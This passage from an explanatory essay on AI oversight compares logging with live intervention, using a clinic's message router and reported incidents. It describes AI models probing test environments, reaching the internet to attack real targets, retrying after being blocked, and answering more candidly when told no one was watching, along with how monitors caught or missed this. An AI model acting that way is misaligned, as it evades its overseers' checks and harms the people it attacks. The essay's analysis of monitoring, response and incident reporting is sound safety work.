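If a system lets a forbidden action through and faithfully records it, the log entry documents a failed control. The post on ISACA's blog makes a similar argument, describing most companies' AI systems as having "instrumentation without intervention". It proposes a layer of software between a request and its execution that can allow, constrain or stop an action. In this layer, a decision point judges whether the action should proceed, and an enforcement point applies that judgement. Many companies have a decision point but no enforcement point, so they can calculate that an action is risky, but the action still goes ahead.

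The argument is right that the patient gains nothing from an accurate log entry about her misrouted message. But an intervention layer also needs a log, because it may fail silently. C7 is already such a layer, and version 14 let 60 messages a day through without raising an error.

Anthropic later tested how much live intervention would have helped in its own incidents by running several monitors over the transcripts of the first three. Its new live monitors, which can halt a run when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, reliably caught the behaviour. The company also tested the classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks. When given the models' actions without the original instructions, these classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, and many of the flagged turns came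 before the model had reached the public internet.

A third tool, from the programming product Claude Code, checks each action before it runs. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks it would have stopped the first two incidents. It may have passed most of the actions in the third because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the tool's instructions allowed.

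A new offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed one of the three incidents.

These results favour live blocking, but Anthropic was testing its own tools and had recently built the live monitors with this kind of escape in mind. The monitors might do worse on an incident that nobody has seen yet. Blocking an action also doesn't always end the attempt. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the tool also blocked, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

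Intervention also disrupts legitimate work when that work involves actions that look dangerous. Anthropic doesn't use the Fable 5 classifiers or the Claude Code tool in its cybersecurity evaluations, because they would flag too much of the work it wants to measure. The clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it sent every message that mentions pain to a clinician, the queue would grow so long that patients with heart attacks would have to wait.

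### What logs contribute

Anthropic needed the logged transcripts to test its new monitors. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it, and added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests. OpenAI, whose disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. In each case, a record of one failure gave people a reason to look for others or a way to test a safeguard against them.

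Logs also let organisations help the people affected. The clinic can phone the 420 patients only because it can identify them. In Australia, OpenAI promised support to the agencies involved and money to strengthen cyber defences. It could hardly have offered this help without knowing which agencies its models had affected. The released emails let the public trace the nine days OpenAI's warning took to reach the prime minister's office. Records of what OpenAI's staff knew in June 2025 may also matter to the court in British Columbia. Such scrutiny gives companies a motive to record less, so leaving the choice entirely to them would be unwise.

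The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment, so a log that nobody reads should deter very little. If the clinic checks a random 1% of accesses to patients' files, a nurse who opens a neighbour's file once has a 1% chance of being caught, and one who does it 50 times has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The checks would probably discourage habitual snooping more than a single look.

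It is even less clear that logging deters AI models. The models in Anthropic's incidents worked for about 10 to 34 hours in runs that left full transcripts, and the recording did not restrain them. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Observation may therefore make a model less candid without making its actions safer, although an experiment on answers can't establish how a model would act.

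Companies may respond better to the prospect of exposure. OpenAI changed its notification practice after the Medicare case became public, but this doesn't show that the risk of a scandal had prevented anything beforehand.

### Owners, deadlines and the authority to stop

Whether an alarm protects anyone depends on how people respond in the hours after it. The three responses compared here assume that the clinicians' hourly test messages expose the fault in C7. The times include the wait for the next test.

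| Response | Time from fault to stop | Messages misrouted | Patients harmed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm goes to a shared inbox, and a manager must approve any change | 48 hours | 120 | 2.4 |
| The alarm goes to a technician on call, who may restore version 13 | 2 hours | 5 | 0.1 |
| The software restores version 13 by itself | 30 minutes | 1 or 2 | 0.025 |

All three responses use the same log and the same test. The first harms about 24 times as many patients as the second because they differ in who receives the alarm and what those people are allowed to do about it.

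When alarms go to a shared inbox, each person can assume that someone else has read them. The clinic should name one person for each alarm and a deputy for when that person is asleep or on holiday. If neither acknowledges the alarm within 15 minutes, the software should call the clinical lead. In larger organisations, the ISACA post points out, the power to intervene may be divided between security staff, the engineers who run the platform and the teams that build each application. It suggests that security staff set the thresholds, platform engineers build the mechanism and application teams connect their systems to it. This division is sensible, but it still needs one person with the authority to stop the system at any hour.

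Who can stop a system should depend on how much harm an unnecessary stop would do. Restoring version 13 unnecessarily would do the clinic very little harm, so the technician shouldn't need permission, especially since 30 messages would be misrouted during a twelve-hour overnight wait for a manager. The clinical lead should decide whether to switch off the whole routing system, because staff would then have to read every message themselves. Staff who disagree with a decision not to act also need a way to appeal it to someone else. Some of OpenAI's employees wanted to warn the police, and a second reviewer who hadn't taken part in the first decision could at least have considered their reasons.

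Deadlines should also cover reporting to people outside the organisation. Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. The recommendations include mandatory reporting of AI incidents within set deadlines. The review also proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model and take no reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 but has so far promised only to consider the criminal provisions.

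When a reporting deadline starts will matter as much as how long it is. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of documenting the incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But a deadline that starts only when a company knows of an incident would not have shortened the first 54 days, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to search the logs.

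### Holds, delays and reversible actions

When a test fails, the clinic's software can also automatically hold all routine replies that staff haven't yet sent, which gives a nurse a chance to find the patients who wrote after the fault began. If an hour's messages are waiting, the nurse has about 290 to read, which takes almost five hours at a minute each. The search would be much quicker if the software first listed the messages that match version 13's phrases. The hold also needs a deadline, or it will cause the delay it is meant to prevent. Messages that nobody has read within an hour should move to the same-day nurse.

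Delayed execution makes the system wait before each action of a certain kind, whether or not an alarm has sounded, which increases *w* in the formula. If a bank holds large transfers to new recipients for 24 hours, a fault that staff find and repair within a day costs customers nothing. A delay would be useless for replies to patients with chest pain, because waiting harms them. The clinic could use one for cancelled appointments, keeping each slot free for a day in case the patient never meant to cancel.

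Reversible actions achieve the same without making anyone wait. The clinic's system might archive messages instead of deleting them, and keep the previous version of a medication list whenever somebody changes it. Some actions can't be made reversible. In the Medicare case, the agency could delete the files the agent had written and replace any exposed passwords, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of the data to OpenAI's model. Organisations should therefore control access to confidential information with permissions and blocking, rather than rely on logs to detect improper access later.

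### Drills with planted faults

The clinic can test whether its staff would respond in time by planting a fault. For example, it could invent patients whose messages about chest symptoms go to a copy of C7 with some phrases missing, and connect the copy to the real alarms. Only the person running the drill knows when it will begin. That person records how long it takes for the alarm to sound, for someone to acknowledge it, for the faulty copy to stop running and for someone to phone the first invented patient, timing each step separately to show which was slow.

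A few successful drills are only modest evidence. If staff meet the deadline in all ten drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, since that rate would produce ten successes about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The drills should also vary, because staff who have practised only with missing phrases may be slow to recognise a log that has stopped receiving entries or a changed model.

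Some drills should begin on a Friday afternoon. A pause like the one at Services Australia, from Friday afternoon to Monday morning, would misroute more than 160 of the clinic's messages.
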